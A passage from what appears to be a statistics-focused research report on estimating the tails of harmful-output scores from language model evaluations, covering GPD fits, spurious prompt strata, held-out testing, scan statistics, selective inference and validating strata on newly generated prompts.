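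Zhou first ran a pilot that added four amounts of random noise to the input embeddings of a Qwen model, with 2,000 prompts and 100 exceedances per amount. The estimated shape was 0.69 without noise and 0.97 with a moderate amount, an apparent difference of 0.28. With 30,000 prompts, the estimates were 0.907 and 0.916, a difference of 0.009.

The formula predicts that a pilot of this size would be unreliable. Each estimate had a standard error of nearly 0.2, so four independent estimates of the same shape would typically span about 0.4 from lowest to highest by chance alone. The difference of 0.28 was smaller than that.

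A goodness-of-fit test did not detect the problem. Zhou used the Anderson–Darling test, which gives a low p-value when the observed exceedances disagree with the fitted GPD. All four pilot fits passed, with p-values from 0.61 to 0.86. But with 100 exceedances, GPDs with quite different shapes can all be compatible with the data.

Tail estimates from very small strata are biased as well as noisy. *Improved inference on risk measures for univariate extremes* (2020) simulated samples of 20 to 50 observations from a generalized Pareto distribution (GPD) and found that the standard estimates of the shape were too low and those of the scale too high. The two errors partly cancel, but forecasts far into the tail still tend to underestimate extreme events, so an analysis of small strata can miss a dangerous tail as well as report one that doesn't exist.

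### Scores with an upper limit

In Zhou's larger run, the four estimated shapes at the top 5% of scores ranged from 0.91 to 1.21. These values would imply extremely heavy tails, but a Detoxify score can't exceed 1. The goodness-of-fit test rejected the GPD for three of the four models. At the top 1%, the estimate for Mistral-Nemo was −1.01 because many of its scores had piled up just below the limit. About 14% of those exceedances were above 0.9.

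Zhou removed the limit with the logit transform, which replaces a score s with log(s/(1 − s)). This spreads out scores near 1, so 0.9 becomes 2.2 and 0.99 becomes 4.6. At the top 1% of transformed scores, all four models passed the goodness-of-fit test, and their shapes ranged from −0.18 to about zero, so the tails were no longer heavy.

The heavy tails probably come from the change of scale that turns the elicitation score ψ into T. For small s, the logit is close to log s, so an exponential tail on the logit scale looks like a power law on the original scale until the scores get close to 1. The difference of 0.009 between the noisy and clean Qwen runs was also measured on the original scale. After the transform, the difference was 0.079 at the top 3% and 0.036 at the top 2%, with overlapping confidence intervals.

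The elicitation score has no upper limit, but estimates of it can have one. If a prompt fails in all 100 samples, its estimated failure probability is 1 and its estimated score is infinite. Capping infinite scores at a finite value creates the same pile-up.

The transform also can't restore information that the classifier lost. A fictional violent threat, a rant about a football club and a quoted argument all scored between 0.995 and 0.998. On the logit scale they range from 5.3 to 6.1, but the extra distance is probably little help in judging which text is worse.

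### A difference at only one threshold

Before the main run, Zhou set the conditions for accepting a difference in shape. The two models had to be nearly equal in average toxicity, both overall and in the worst tenth. Each needed at least 500 exceedances and an acceptable GPD fit, and each estimate had to stay stable when the threshold changed slightly.

Zhou compared all six pairs of models on the logit scale at five thresholds. At the top 3%, the shape estimates for Qwen and Llama-3.1-8B differed by 0.139, and their confidence intervals did not overlap. That was the only one of the 30 comparisons to meet every condition except stability. It failed stability because Qwen's estimate shifted by more than 0.05 when Zhou moved the threshold to the top 5% or the top 1%. A developer who had tried only the top 3% would have reported the difference as real.

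Zhou has weaker evidence for the conclusion that no pair of models differed in shape than for the false positives that led to it. The final comparison used the top 1%, which left only 300 of the required 500 exceedances per model. Only one pair was similar enough in average toxicity to compare, and its shapes differed by 0.095. In simulations with about 1,500 exceedances per group, the acceptance rule detected a true difference of 0.10 less than half the time. Nobody has shown that the rule accepts a real difference in language model data.

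A second score, based on how unlikely the same replies were according to another model, failed the goodness-of-fit test for every model tested. The most unlikely replies included computer code, website boilerplate and stray end-of-text markers. Zhou suggests that the tail was a mixture of different kinds of text. An algorithm that learns strata could separate these kinds correctly and still not help forecast harm, because the score measures how unlikely a reply is, not how harmful it is.

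### Differences in scale

Scale needs much less data. With a standard error of 1/√n for the log of each scale, detecting a ratio of r between the scales of two exponential tails takes

n ≥ 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / (log r)²

exceedances per group. For a fourfold difference, that is about 9. The table compares scale with shape, using the same 5% false-positive rate and 80% chance of detection. The last column assumes a random evaluation in which the smaller group makes up 1% of prompts and 5% of its prompts pass the threshold.

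| Difference between two groups | Exceedances per group | Evaluation prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Scale, fourfold | 9 | 18,000 |
| Scale, twofold | 33 | 66,000 |
| Scale, 1.5-fold | 96 | 192,000 |
| Shape, 0.20 | 393 | 786,000 |
| Shape, 0.10 | 1,570 | 3.1 million |
| Shape, 0.05 | 6,280 | 12.6 million |

Getting nine exceedances can still require a large evaluation. In the earlier example with one rare dangerous prompt in 1,000, the two groups' scales differ fourfold. With a common threshold of s = 3, about 22% of the rare prompts are exceedances, so collecting nine rare exceedances takes about 40,000 prompts in total. The common group supplies about 100 exceedances in those 40,000 prompts. By the formula, four or five rare exceedances would then be enough, but the normal approximation behind it is unreliable for such small numbers.

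This calculation assumes the developer already knows which prompts are rare. If the developer has to search 200 candidate groups and wants to keep the chance of any false positive below 5%, each comparison needs a stricter cut-off. The 1.96 in the formula becomes 3.66, the required number of exceedances rises from 9 to 22, and the evaluation needs about 100,000 prompts.

### What a developer can do while learning strata

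The simplest way to avoid false strata is to use few strata. If the 10,000 prompts in the random example form ten groups of 1,000, no group can reach 20 times the overall failure rate, because that would take 40 failures. Some group still reaches three times the overall rate about 11% of the time. However, large groups hide small ones. Suppose ten prompts fail half the time and belong to a group of 1,000 in which the others fail 0.1% of the time. The group's failure rate is about 0.6%, which gives little sign that any of its prompts fails so often.

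A minimum number of exceedances per stratum prevents the algorithm from fitting a tail to two or three scores. Gnecco, Terefe and Engelke (2022), in *Extremal Random Forests*, use many randomised trees to weight observations when fitting a GPD for a particular input. They found that the minimum leaf size was the most important setting, because small leaves made the estimated shape unstable. In their simulations, cross-validation chose among minimums of 10, 40 and 100 observations.

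A minimum number of exceedances per stratum is hardest for rare groups to meet. In the example with one dangerous prompt in 1,000, a minimum of 50 exceedances above s = 3 would require about 224,000 prompts. A minimum can also eliminate a safe stratum. A stratum with 5,000 prompts and only two exceedances has an unknown tail, but its exceedance rate is almost certainly below 0.13%. Merging it with a riskier neighbour would lose that information. It's better to keep its own rate and use the tail of a larger group.

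Penalties pull uncertain estimates towards a common value. Gnecco and colleagues add a term λ(ξ − ξ₀)² to the fit, where ξ is a region's shape parameter and ξ₀ is usually the shape fitted to all the data. With λ = 0 each region has its own shape, and a very large λ makes all the shapes equal. *Penalized estimation of GEV parameters for extreme quantile regression* (2026) found in simulations with 30 to 60 features that a penalised forest predicted the 99th percentile more accurately than an unpenalised one.

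The penalty most affects the estimates based on the least data. Suppose the common shape is 0 and the penalty acts like a prior with a standard deviation of 0.1 around it. A stratum with an estimated shape of 0.5 and a standard error of 0.2 then gets a shape of 0.1, which means a nearly exponential tail, even if its true shape is 0.5. With 100 times as many exceedances, the standard error would be 0.02 and the shape would be 0.48.

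Gelman and Price found that pulling the county averages towards the overall mean reverses the bias in the maps. A county with one measured home then had a 2.4% chance of appearing among the highlighted counties, compared with 13% for a county with 261. They suggest drawing several maps, each with one plausible set of true values, so that a county without data appears on about one map in ten, as it should. A forecaster could similarly compute the forecast for many plausible sets of tail parameters instead of using one penalised estimate per stratum.

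Giving all strata the same shape is the extreme case of penalizing differences between their shapes. When the scale and shape are both unknown, their estimation errors are linked, because a larger scale and a smaller shape can fit nearly the same data. According to the formulas in *Robust Estimators in Generalized Pareto Models* (2010), when the true shape is zero, having to estimate it doubles the variance of the estimated scale. Fixing the shape in advance therefore halves the number of exceedances needed to compare scales in that case.

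If the common shape is wrong, the error grows farther into the tail. Suppose one stratum has a scale of 0.5 and a shape of 0.5, but the forecaster assumes a shape of zero. The best-fitting exponential tail then has a scale of 1. It underestimates the chance of an excess above 3 only slightly, but it underestimates the chance of an excess above 6 by a factor of 8, and above 12 by a factor of nearly 1,000. The opposite can also happen. *A Bayesian spatial hierarchical model for extreme precipitation in Great Britain* (2017) describes how a few severe events in south-east England determined the shape for a whole region.

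Developers can also settle on the features before they see any failures. Repantis and colleagues required this for every property they tested. They split numerical properties, such as question length, at the median, calculated without using the errors. The same rule can apply to clustering. The study of geospatial searches chose a random seed whose quality score was close to the median, to avoid picking the best-looking run.

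Choosing the features before the test limits how closely the strata can follow chance patterns in the data, but it isn't enough by itself. In the random example, the chance of a false alarm would still be 62% even if all 200 clusters had been chosen before the test. Repantis and colleagues acknowledge that their procedure can't find a kind of failure that nobody proposed. A developer who notices a new kind while reading the failures can add a feature for it, but then needs new data to estimate its failure rate.

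## How can discovered strata be tested on held-out data?

A developer can't confirm a stratum with the same evaluation data that revealed it. The algorithm picked the group because its failures or scores looked unusual in those data, so they will look unusual in any test that reuses them. Held-out data, meaning observations that played no part in forming the strata, avoid this problem. Other methods use all the data to both find and test strata, and adjust the test to account for the search.

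### Why the original data can't confirm a stratum

Most tests report a p-value, which is the chance of seeing a difference at least this large if the groups were the same. The calculation assumes someone chose the groups before seeing the data, which isn't true of a cluster a developer picked because it looked the worst of 200.

Gao, Bien and Witten (2020), in *Selective Inference for Hierarchical Clustering*, drew 100 points from a single normal distribution, sorted them into three clusters with a standard algorithm, and tested whether two of the clusters had different means. Over 2,000 repetitions, the ordinary test gave small p-values far too often. *Testing for a difference in means of a single feature after clustering* (2023) notes that clustering algorithms return distinct clusters even when all the data come from one population.

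Regression trees have the same problem with the response variable. Athey and Imbens (2015) explain in *Recursive Partitioning for Heterogeneous Causal Effects* that a tree tends to group values that are extreme by chance in the same leaf, so the leaf's average is more extreme than it would be in new data.

### Sample splitting

The simplest remedy is to split the prompts at random into a learning part and a test part, as in the repair for failure clusters. The developer uses only the learning part to choose the strata and write the membership rule, then runs an ordinary test on the test part to check whether the strata differ. If there are several comparisons, the test needs a stricter cut-off.

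The developer can try any number of settings on the learning part but can validly use the test part only once, because revising the strata in response to the test results turns the test part into learning data.

Gao and colleagues show that splitting the data can still produce false positives. They clustered half of their points, assigned the other half to those clusters, and compared the clusters' average positions in the second half. The false positives remained because they had assigned the test points by position and then tested for a difference in position. Strata avoid this problem if the assignment rule uses only the prompt and the test compares only failures or scores. The problem returns if the rule also uses features of the answer, such as a description of what went wrong.

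The two parts also have to be independent. *Generalized data thinning using sufficient statistics* (Dharamshi, Neufeld and colleagues, 2023) lists dependent observations among the cases where splitting doesn't work. If an evaluation contains 25 rewordings of each request, as the one by Angell and colleagues did, all 25 should go in the same part.

### What splitting costs with twenty failures

Suppose an evaluation again has 10,000 prompts in 200 embedding clusters of 50, but one cluster has a true failure rate of 8%. That cluster produces about 4 failures, and another 16 are scattered at random across the other clusters. The developer splits the prompts in half, picks any cluster with at least two failures in the learning half, and tests it on the other half.

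The dangerous cluster passes the first step about 61% of the time. In the test half, one failure among its 25 prompts is usually enough for a p-value below 0.05, because if ten failures were scattered at random among 5,000 prompts, at least one would land among those 25 only 4.9% of the time. The cluster passes both steps about half the time. If no cluster were dangerous, the procedure would still report a dangerous cluster in about 1% of evaluations.

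So in this example, splitting removes nearly all the false strata but misses half of the real ones. The estimated failure rate is also imprecise. If the test half has two failures among the 25 prompts, the estimate is 8%, with a 95% confidence interval of 1% to 26%.

### Honest trees

Athey and Imbens call a tree "honest" if it uses one sample to choose the leaves and another to make estimates within them. They call conventional trees, which use the same data for both, "adaptive". They developed honest trees to find groups of people who respond differently to a treatment, and in their simulations the confidence intervals covered the true effect at the nominal rate.

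They also change the rule for choosing splits. Because a separate sample will remove the bias from the leaf estimates, the rule can ignore that bias and balance the benefit of finer groups against the noise of estimating a small leaf from few observations. It therefore avoids some splits that look good in the learning sample but would leave too little data for estimation.

Athey and Imbens's main idea, which they applied to averages, also works for tails. A leaf chosen using separate data is a fixed group, so any valid method for fitting a GPD to a fixed group can be used on it. In the earlier example of 50 clusters with identical tails and five exceedances each, the worst cluster's estimated scale was 2.2 times its true scale. Five new exceedances from that cluster would give an estimate that is right on average.

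Here too, splitting the data does the most harm for rare groups. The evaluation of 10,000 prompts with one dangerous prompt in 1,000 had 103 exceedances, only 3 of them from the dangerous prompts. Any split leaves one half with at most one of those three, so the developer has too little data either to find the group or to estimate its tail. Collecting new prompts from the suspected stratum solves this better than splitting the old ones.

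### Scan statistics

Without splitting the data, a scan statistic tests whether the worst group is worse than the worst group that the same search would find in random data. Epidemiologists developed the method to investigate apparent disease clusters. *Spatial disease clusters* (1995) introduced Kulldorff's spatial scan statistic, which moves a window of changing size across a map to find where cases are most concentrated, and applied it to leukaemia data from upstate New York. *Evaluating cluster alarms* applied a space-time version to an apparent excess of brain cancer in Los Alamos, New Mexico. The excess was not statistically significant after the test accounted for the search.

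For prompts, the map can be an embedding space or a list of tags:

1. List the candidate groups, such as every prompt with its nearest 10, 20 or 50 neighbours.
2. Score each group by how much its failures exceed the expected number.
3. Record the highest score.
4. Shuffle the failure labels across all the prompts and repeat steps 1 to 3. Do this 999 times.
5. The p-value is (1 + the number of shuffles whose highest score matches or beats the real one) / 1,000.

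Step 4 has to repeat everything that used the failures, including any clustering and any choice between settings. Saban's permutation test for FailureScope did not repeat the clustering, which made the test too easy to pass.

For 20 failures in 200 fixed clusters of 50, the p-values can be calculated without shuffling:

| Failures in the worst cluster | p-value if the developer had named the cluster in advance | p-value allowing for the search |
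|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.004 | 0.62 |
| 3 | 0.00013 | 0.025 |
| 4 | 0.0000025 | 0.0005 |

Three failures in one cluster are therefore enough for a significant result. The cluster with an 8% failure rate has at least three failures 77% of the time, so the scan finds it more often than splitting does. But the scan doesn't estimate the rate on fresh data. When the cluster passes, its observed failure rate averages 9.4%, and the overestimate would be larger for a weaker effect.

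Shuffling labels across all prompts assumes that every prompt was equally likely to fail. If the developer already knows that long prompts fail more often, shuffling labels only among prompts of similar length tests whether a group is dangerous for some reason other than length. The labels for rewordings of the same request should stay together during the shuffle.

### Scanning every combination of features

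In *Identifying Significant Predictive Bias in Classifiers*, Zhang and Neill (2016) scan for groups for which a classifier's predicted probabilities are too high or too low. A group is defined by a set of allowed values for each feature, such as "under 25 or over 60, and male". Even four features with five values each give nearly a million groups.

Their score allows each observation i to have its own predicted probability p_i. If y_i is 1 when the event happens and 0 otherwise, the score of group S is the maximum over q of

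log q × Σ y_i − Σ log(1 − p_i + q p_i)

where both sums run over the members of S, and q is the factor by which the group's true odds differ from the predicted odds. For prompts, p_i could be the overall failure rate or a prediction from known features such as length. With an overall rate of 0.2%, a cluster of 50 prompts scores 7.4 if it has three failures and 4.1 if it has two.

The search avoids checking every group:

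1. Start with some group and put the features in random order.
2. Take one feature, allow all its values, and find the best set of values while the other features stay fixed. A mathematical property of the score means that sorting the values leaves only a short list of sets to compare.
3. Do the same for each of the other features.
4. Repeat with a new random order until the score stops improving.

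The search is fast but can miss the best overall group. To get a p-value, Zhang and Neill simulate new outcomes from the predicted probabilities and run the whole search on each simulated dataset. The simulation replaces the shuffle and lets each observation have a different risk.

They applied the scan to data on 6,172 people from COMPAS, a system that predicts whether defendants will reoffend. Among defendants with more than five earlier offences, the predicted reoffending rate was 60% and the actual rate was 72%. After they corrected for earlier offences, the scan found that 60% of men under 25 reoffended, compared with a prediction of 50%. In a wider set of tests, they held out half the data. The groups found in the first half were biased in the same direction in the held-out half, but by less. The winner's curse predicts this shrinkage, which is a good reason to follow a scan with held-out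 estimates.

The same procedure works for tails. The score is the gain in log-likelihood from giving a group its own GPD, and the developer shuffles the excesses among the prompts above the threshold. For a tail tree, the developer regrows the tree after each shuffle. This tests only the tails, so testing the exceedance rates requires a separate scan, with labels marking which prompts passed the threshold.

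### Correcting the p-value for the search

Selective inference also uses all the data, but it adjusts the p-value by calculation. The adjusted p-value measures how surprising the observed difference is among only those datasets that would have produced the same groups.

Suppose two groups differ by 3 standard errors, and the algorithm would have formed them only if they differed by at least 2.8. The ordinary p-value is 0.003. But among differences of at least 2.8 standard errors that arise by chance, 53% are at least 3, so the corrected p-value is 0.53.

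Gao and colleagues do this for hierarchical clustering. They move two clusters together or apart along the line between their centres and find the distances at which the algorithm would still return the same clusters. In one of their examples, the observed distance was 4, and the algorithm returned the same clusters at any distance of 2.8 or more. To get the p-value, they compare the observed distance with random distances in that range.

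This test checks whether two clusters of embeddings are separate, but a forecaster usually needs to know whether their failures differ. If the clusters were formed from the prompts alone, an ordinary comparison of scores works, with a correction for the number of clusters. Selective inference matters when the scores helped form the groups, as in a regression tree.

*Tree-Values* (Neufeld, Gao and Witten, 2021) provides such a test for ordinary regression trees. The test compares the average response in two neighbouring regions and considers only datasets in which the tree would still contain both. Unlike honest estimation, it uses all the data to build the tree. *Inference with Randomized Regression Trees* (2024) adds random noise to the rule that chooses the splits, with the aim of improving on both Tree-Values and data splitting.

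These methods do not carry over directly to tail likelihoods. Tree-Values assumes normally distributed responses with a known variance, and both its proof and its fast calculation depend on that. Excesses above a threshold are strongly skewed, and a tail tree chooses splits by GPD likelihood instead of squared error. An extension, *Selective inference for pruned interaction trees with known unequal variances in randomized trials* (2026), still assumes normal responses with known variances. *Post-selection inference in generalized linear models via parametric programming* (2026) handles other kinds of response, but it covers variable selection in regression, not trees or tails.

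Selective inference also requires the developer to specify the whole procedure in advance, as Dharamshi and colleagues note. It can't correct for a developer trying several embedding models and cluster sizes before settling on a final setup. A shuffle can correct for this if the developer repeats all those attempts for every shuffle.

### Splitting each observation

Data thinning splits each observation into two independent parts instead of splitting the set of observations. *Data thinning for convolution-closed distributions* (Neufeld, Dharamshi and colleagues, 2023) shows how to do this for several common distributions.

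Counts of failures are the easiest data to split. If a developer samples 100 answers per prompt, 50 can go to learning and 50 to testing. A developer who has kept only the total number of failures can get the same result by randomly dividing the 100 failures and successes into two halves. Dharamshi and colleagues prove that no method can split a single yes/no outcome into independent parts, so this is impossible with only one answer per prompt.

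Thinning the answers tests less than it seems to, because the same prompts appear on both sides of the split. Suppose a cluster contains two prompts that each fail half the time, and the evaluation included them by chance. Both halves of the answers will show that these two prompts are dangerous, but neither will show whether other prompts in the cluster are, which a stratum has to predict.

Thinning the excesses avoids this if the tail is exponential. For each excess y, the developer draws a random number Z between 0 and 1 from a Beta(½, ½) distribution, then uses yZ for learning and y(1 − Z) for testing. The two parts are independent whatever the scale, and each carries as much information about the scale as half the exceedances would. The total information is unchanged, but all three rare exceedances in the earlier example would contribute to both parts.

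Dharamshi and colleagues' list of distributions includes the Pareto with a known lower limit but not the GPD with an unknown scale and shape. If the developer thins a heavy tail as though it were exponential, the parts are no longer independent. With a shape of 0.2, their correlation is about 0.11. A group with high values in the learning part would then tend to have high values in the test part too, so some false strata would pass the test.

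### Testing for a common tail index

Yang (2026), in *Testing Tail-Index Homogeneity via Exceedance—Covariate Independence*, tests directly whether the tail index depends on the features, without estimating a tail for each group. For prompts, the test would use the transformed score T = exp(ψ). Yang assumes that for large t, the chance that a prompt with features x has a score above t is

κ(x) × t^(−α(x)) × L(t; x)

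where α(x) is the tail index, κ(x) sets how common high scores are, and L is a correction that approaches 1 as t grows. The null hypothesis is that α(x) is the same for all x, while κ(x) can vary freely.

Among prompts with T above a high threshold w, the chance that T exceeds rw is about r^(−α(x)), because κ(x) cancels. If the tail index α(x) is the same for all prompts, log(T/w) among these prompts is therefore exponentially distributed and independent of the features.

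Since log T is ψ, log(T/w) is how far the elicitation score exceeds its threshold. If the tail of ψ is close to exponential, the test checks for differences in scale, which take less data to detect than differences in shape.

Yang measures dependence with distance covariance, which is zero only when two quantities are independent:

1. For every pair of exceedances, compute the distance between their excesses and the distance between their features. This gives two square tables.
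2. From each entry, subtract the average of its row and the average of its column, then add the average of the whole table.
3. Multiply the matching entries of the two tables and average the products.
4. Shuffle the excesses among the exceedances and repeat. Reject a common tail index if the real value is higher than 95% of the shuffled ones.

The measure can detect curved relationships and interactions between features, which a straight-line regression would miss.

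### Learning two groups on a fifth of the data

A single threshold for all prompts can weaken the test, because the heaviest-tailed prompts make up a growing share of the exceedances as the threshold rises. In the example with one dangerous prompt in 1,000, about 97% of the scores above s = 7 come from the dangerous group, which leaves too few common prompts for a comparison.

Yang's solution is to divide the prompts into two groups that probably have different tails and keep equal numbers of top scores from each. Each excess is measured from its own group's threshold. The groups come from a random fifth of the data:

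1. In this learning part, take the highest 30% of scores.
2. Mark the top quarter of those, which is 7.5% of the learning part.
3. Fit a probit model, a regression for yes/no outcomes, that predicts the mark from the features, their squares and their products. Among prompts that pass the lower threshold, those with heavier tails are more likely to pass the higher one.
4. Use the model to score the other four fifths, and split them at the median score.
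5. Run the distance-covariance test on the top scores of the two halves.

The test remains valid even if the probit model is wrong. Once fitted on the learning part, the model is a fixed rule that sorts the remaining prompts by their features without using their scores. If the tail index is the same everywhere, the excesses have the same distribution on both sides of any such rule, so shuffling them gives the right comparison. A bad model only makes real differences harder to detect.

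The same argument would hold if a developer replaced the probit model with another rule, such as an embedding cluster or a tag, as long as that rule came from separate data or from the prompts alone. This matters because the probit model would need about 296,000 terms for an embedding with 768 coordinates. Yang's simulations and application used only one or two features, so they don't show how well distance covariance works on whole embeddings.

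The median split also detects broad differences better than rare ones. If the model perfectly identifies the one dangerous prompt in 1,000, and the test keeps the top 5% of each half of 8,000 prompts, only about 4 of the 400 excesses would come from dangerous prompts. Splitting off a smaller stratum and testing many more prompts from it would strengthen the comparison.

Validity also depends on the threshold. At a finite threshold, L can differ between kinds of prompt and create a dependence that isn't due to the tail index. Yang proves that the false-positive rate approaches the chosen level as the data grow, if the threshold rises fast enough to make this error negligible.

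### Size and power in simulations

Yang compared this adaptive test with the version that uses one threshold and with two existing tests, Kinsvater–Fried and Wang–Li, which fit regression models to the tail. The table shows how often each test rejected the hypothesis of a common tail index in 1,000 simulations, with the false-positive rate set to 5%. In the first two rows the tail index was constant, so each test should have rejected the hypothesis about 5% of the time.

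| Tail index | Observations (exceedances) | Adaptive | One threshold | Kinsvater–Fried | Wang–Li |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 2,000 (100) | 5.3% | 5.8% | 2.4% | 3.5% |
| Constant | 5,000 (200) | 4.5% | 7.7% | 3.8% | 3.7% |
| Varies smoothly with one feature, 1.3 to 3.1 | 2,000 (100) | 44% | 24% | 61% | 56% |
| Varies smoothly with one feature, 1.3 to 3.1 | 5,000 (200) | 81% | 48% | 93% | 92% |
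| Depends on the product of two features, 0.4 to 9 | 2,000 (100) | 53% | 18% | 12% | 36% |
| Depends on the product of two features, 0.4 to 9 | 5,000 (200) | 97% | 35% | 11% | 47% |
| Curved pattern the probit model can't fully fit | 2,000 (100) | 33% | 23% | 24% | 41% |
| Curved pattern the probit model can't fully fit | 5,000 (200) | 76% | 42% | 42% | 62% |

In all simulations with a constant tail index, the adaptive test's false-positive rate was between 3.8% and 5.5%. It did best when the tail depended on a combination of features, which is probably the more relevant case for prompts, since a style might be dangerous only for certain topics. The regression tests did better when the tail changed steadily with a single feature. The regression tests used only the two features, while the probit model also used their product, so the comparison on the product somewhat favors Yang's test.

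With 100 exceedances, the adaptive test missed even large differences about half the time. In a separate simulation with the same smooth pattern but a range of only 1.5 to 2.7, the test detected the pattern 22% of the time with 100 exceedances and 47% with 200.

### French motor insurance

Yang applied the tests to 24,944 French motor insurance policies with claims. The features were vehicle power and the driver's bonus-malus level, which reflects past claims. The tests first used the largest 1,247 claims, about 5% of the total, and then the largest 624.

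None of the four tests rejected a common tail index. Yang repeated the adaptive test with ten random splits of the data. With 1,247 claims, the p-values ranged from 0.13 to 0.71, with a median of 0.46. With 624 claims, the median was 0.83. Because the result can depend so much on the split, a developer should fix the split in advance or report results from several, since choosing the one with the lowest p-value would bring back the selection problem.

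The features affected the size of large claims. When the bonus-malus level was one standard deviation higher, the 95th percentile of claim size was about 6% higher and the 97.5th percentile was about 9% higher. But there was no evidence that the tail of the claim distribution fell more slowly for some drivers than for others.

Similarly, one prompt stratum might pass the threshold ten times as often as another and still have the same tail index. Yang's test ignores that difference by design, so a developer also has to compare the exceedance rates, either with a scan or on held-out prompts. If the rates differ but the tail index doesn't, a forecast would use a separate rate for each stratum and one tail for all of them.

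### What a non-rejection shows

A non-rejection means the data are compatible with a common tail. It doesn't show the tails are the same, a point Yang also makes about the insurance result. How much a non-rejection rules out depends on the number of exceedances.

By the earlier formula for comparing scales, a comparison of two known groups with about 620 exceedances each, as in the larger insurance test, would detect a ratio of 1.17 between their tail indices 80% of the time. The adaptive test is probably less sensitive because it has to estimate the groups, but a large difference between the two halves of the insurance data is unlikely.

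With 50 exceedances in each group, the ratio of scales would have to be about 1.75 for the test to detect a difference reliably. If two strata have scales of 0.5 and 0.875, an exceedance in the second is about 170 times as likely to be more than 6 above the threshold. A developer who merged them because the test did not reject equal scales could badly underestimate the risk.

A confidence interval is more informative than a p-value here. If both strata have 50 exceedances and the same estimated scale, the 95% interval for the ratio of their true scales runs from 0.68 to 1.48. The developer can compute the forecast at both ends of the interval and see whether it changes much.

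A rejection in Yang's test shows that the excesses depend on the features somewhere in the data. The cause could be a difference within one of the two groups instead of between them, so a rejection doesn't confirm that the learned groups are the right strata.

### Scoring the forecast on held-out exceedances

Another approach is to check whether the strata improve predictions. The developer fits one GPD to all the exceedances in the learning part and a separate GPD to each stratum, then compares the two on the test part:

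D = Σ [ℓ(y_i; σ and ξ of its stratum) − ℓ(y_i; pooled σ and ξ)]

where ℓ is the GPD log-likelihood and the sum covers the held-out exceedances. A positive D means that the stratified tails gave the new data a higher likelihood. Extra strata improve D only if the differences hold up and the learning part had enough exceedances to estimate them.

The developer can score the exceedance rates in the same way, using every held-out prompt. A prompt above the threshold contributes log(h_j/h), and a prompt below it contributes log((1 − h_j)/(1 − h)), where h_j is the stratum's rate and h is the overall rate. Keeping the totals for rates and tails separate helps because, in a case like the insurance data, separate rates might improve the forecast while separate tails do not.

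This score can favour pooling even when the strata really differ. Suppose a stratum has 3 exceedances in the learning part, the rest of the data have 100, and all the tails are exponential. The table gives the average log-likelihood each method loses per held-out exceedance in that stratum, compared with knowing the true scale.

| True scale of the stratum, compared with the rest | Loss with one pooled tail | Loss with the stratum's own tail |
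|---|---|---|
| The same | Less than 0.01 | 0.32 |
| Twice as large | 0.28 | 0.32 |
| Four times as large | 1.38 | 0.32 |

With so few exceedances, separating the stratum helps if its scale is four times as large, but not if it is twice as large. With a single exceedance in the learning part, the average loss from using the stratum's own tail is infinite, because the estimated scale can be almost zero.

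D can depend heavily on one observation. In the example with a fourfold difference, a single held-out excess of 6 adds 6.7 to D, even if the developer knows the true scale. The developer should therefore calculate D with and without the highest score. A single held-out score can also make D minus infinity if the stratum's fitted shape is negative, which bounds the tail, and the score lies beyond the fitted endpoint. Constraining the fitted shape to zero or above prevents this.

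The test part also can't be the data used to choose the number of strata. Farkas and colleagues prune their trees by the fit on left-out data, which is the same kind of score, so the selected tree's score is slightly too good. An unbiased D requires a third part of the data, not used for pruning.

Even a large third part can check the forecast only as far into the tail as its prompts reach. Among 10,000 held-out prompts, about ten will pass the level that one prompt in 1,000 exceeds, so the developer can compare the forecast with the count there. But 99% of samples of that size will have no prompt above the level that one in a million exceeds, so the forecast there still depends on the fitted shape.

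## Do discovered strata hold on new prompts, and can people use them?

A developer can test a prompt stratum at once, using past traffic or new prompts that a language model writes to fit the stratum's description, whereas an insurer testing a flood stratum has to wait for more floods. The developer can therefore use the whole evaluation to find the stratum and still test it on prompts that played no part in the search, which avoids the main drawback of sample splitting.

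### Testing a stratum on new prompts

The test has five steps:

1. Describe the stratum in a sentence, such as "requests for chemical procedures written in verse".
2. Collect new members. Another language model can write them from the description, or a classifier can pick them out of logged traffic.
3. Confirm membership. A person or a judge model reads each new prompt, without seeing how the model answered, and removes any that don't fit.
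4. Run the model on the remaining prompts and measure the failure rate.
5. Run it on matched prompts from outside the stratum, which are as similar as possible but lack the defining feature, and compare the rates.

Step 3 has to be blind because many prompts will be borderline. If the model fails on 4 of 200 new prompts, the failure rate is 2%. A judge who could see the answers might keep the four failures and dismiss half of the other prompts as poor examples of verse, which would raise the rate to 3.9%.

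The description has to be precise. *DISCERN* (Menon and Srivastava, 2024) automated this step for text classifiers. One language model describes a cluster with a high error rate, and a second checks which examples fit the description. The first model then rewrites the description, up to five times, until it fits more than 80% of the cluster and less than 20% of the other examples.

That standard is too loose for a rare stratum. If a cluster contains 50 of 10,000 prompts, a description that just passes would fit 40 of its members and nearly 2,000 other prompts. If the model fails on 4% of prompts in the cluster and 0.2% of the others, it would fail on only about 0.27% of the prompts that fit the description. The developer would wrongly conclude that the cluster was harmless. For a group this small, the description should fit at most about one in 1,000 prompts outside it.

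### Three failures in 150 prompts

Suppose the true failure rate is 4% in a stratum and 0.2% elsewhere. The developer runs 150 new members once each and accepts the stratum if at least three fail. The chance of accepting it is

1 − 0.96^150 − 150 × 0.04 × 0.96^149 − 11,175 × 0.04² × 0.96^148 ≈ 0.94

where the subtracted terms are the chances of zero, one and two failures. If the group is really no worse than the rest, the same formula with 0.002 in place of 0.04 gives a false alarm rate of about 0.4%.

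| True failure rate of the group | Chance of three or more failures in 150 |
|---|---|
| 0.2% | 0.4% |
| 1% | 19% |
| 2% | 58% |
| 4% | 94% |
| 8% | Over 99.9% |

The lower rows are less relevant than they look because of the winner's curse. If a model failed on two of a cluster's 50 evaluation prompts, the observed failure rate is 4%, but the true rate is probably lower. Detecting a true rate of 1% with similar reliability takes about 1,300 new prompts and a threshold of eight failures.

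This works better than splitting the data in the earlier example, where splitting found a cluster of 50 prompts with an 8% failure rate only about half the time. When the search uses all 10,000 prompts, the cluster has at least two failures 92% of the time, and it then almost always passes the test on new prompts. The test would need about 230 extra prompts on average, including those used to test false candidates.

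The calculation assumes that the new prompts are independent, but a language model asked for 150 examples may repeat itself. Suppose the 0.2% failure rate elsewhere comes from one request in 250 that fails half the time. If the 150 prompts are 15 rewordings of each of ten requests, the false alarm rate rises from 0.4% to about 4%, because one such request among the ten is enough to pass the test.

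New prompts can also provide scores for fitting the tail. In the example with one dangerous prompt in 1,000, 150 new prompts from the dangerous group would give about 48 scores above s = 2.3. Those would be enough to estimate the tail's scale to within about a third if the tail is exponential, but its shape only to within about 0.3.

### Matched prompts

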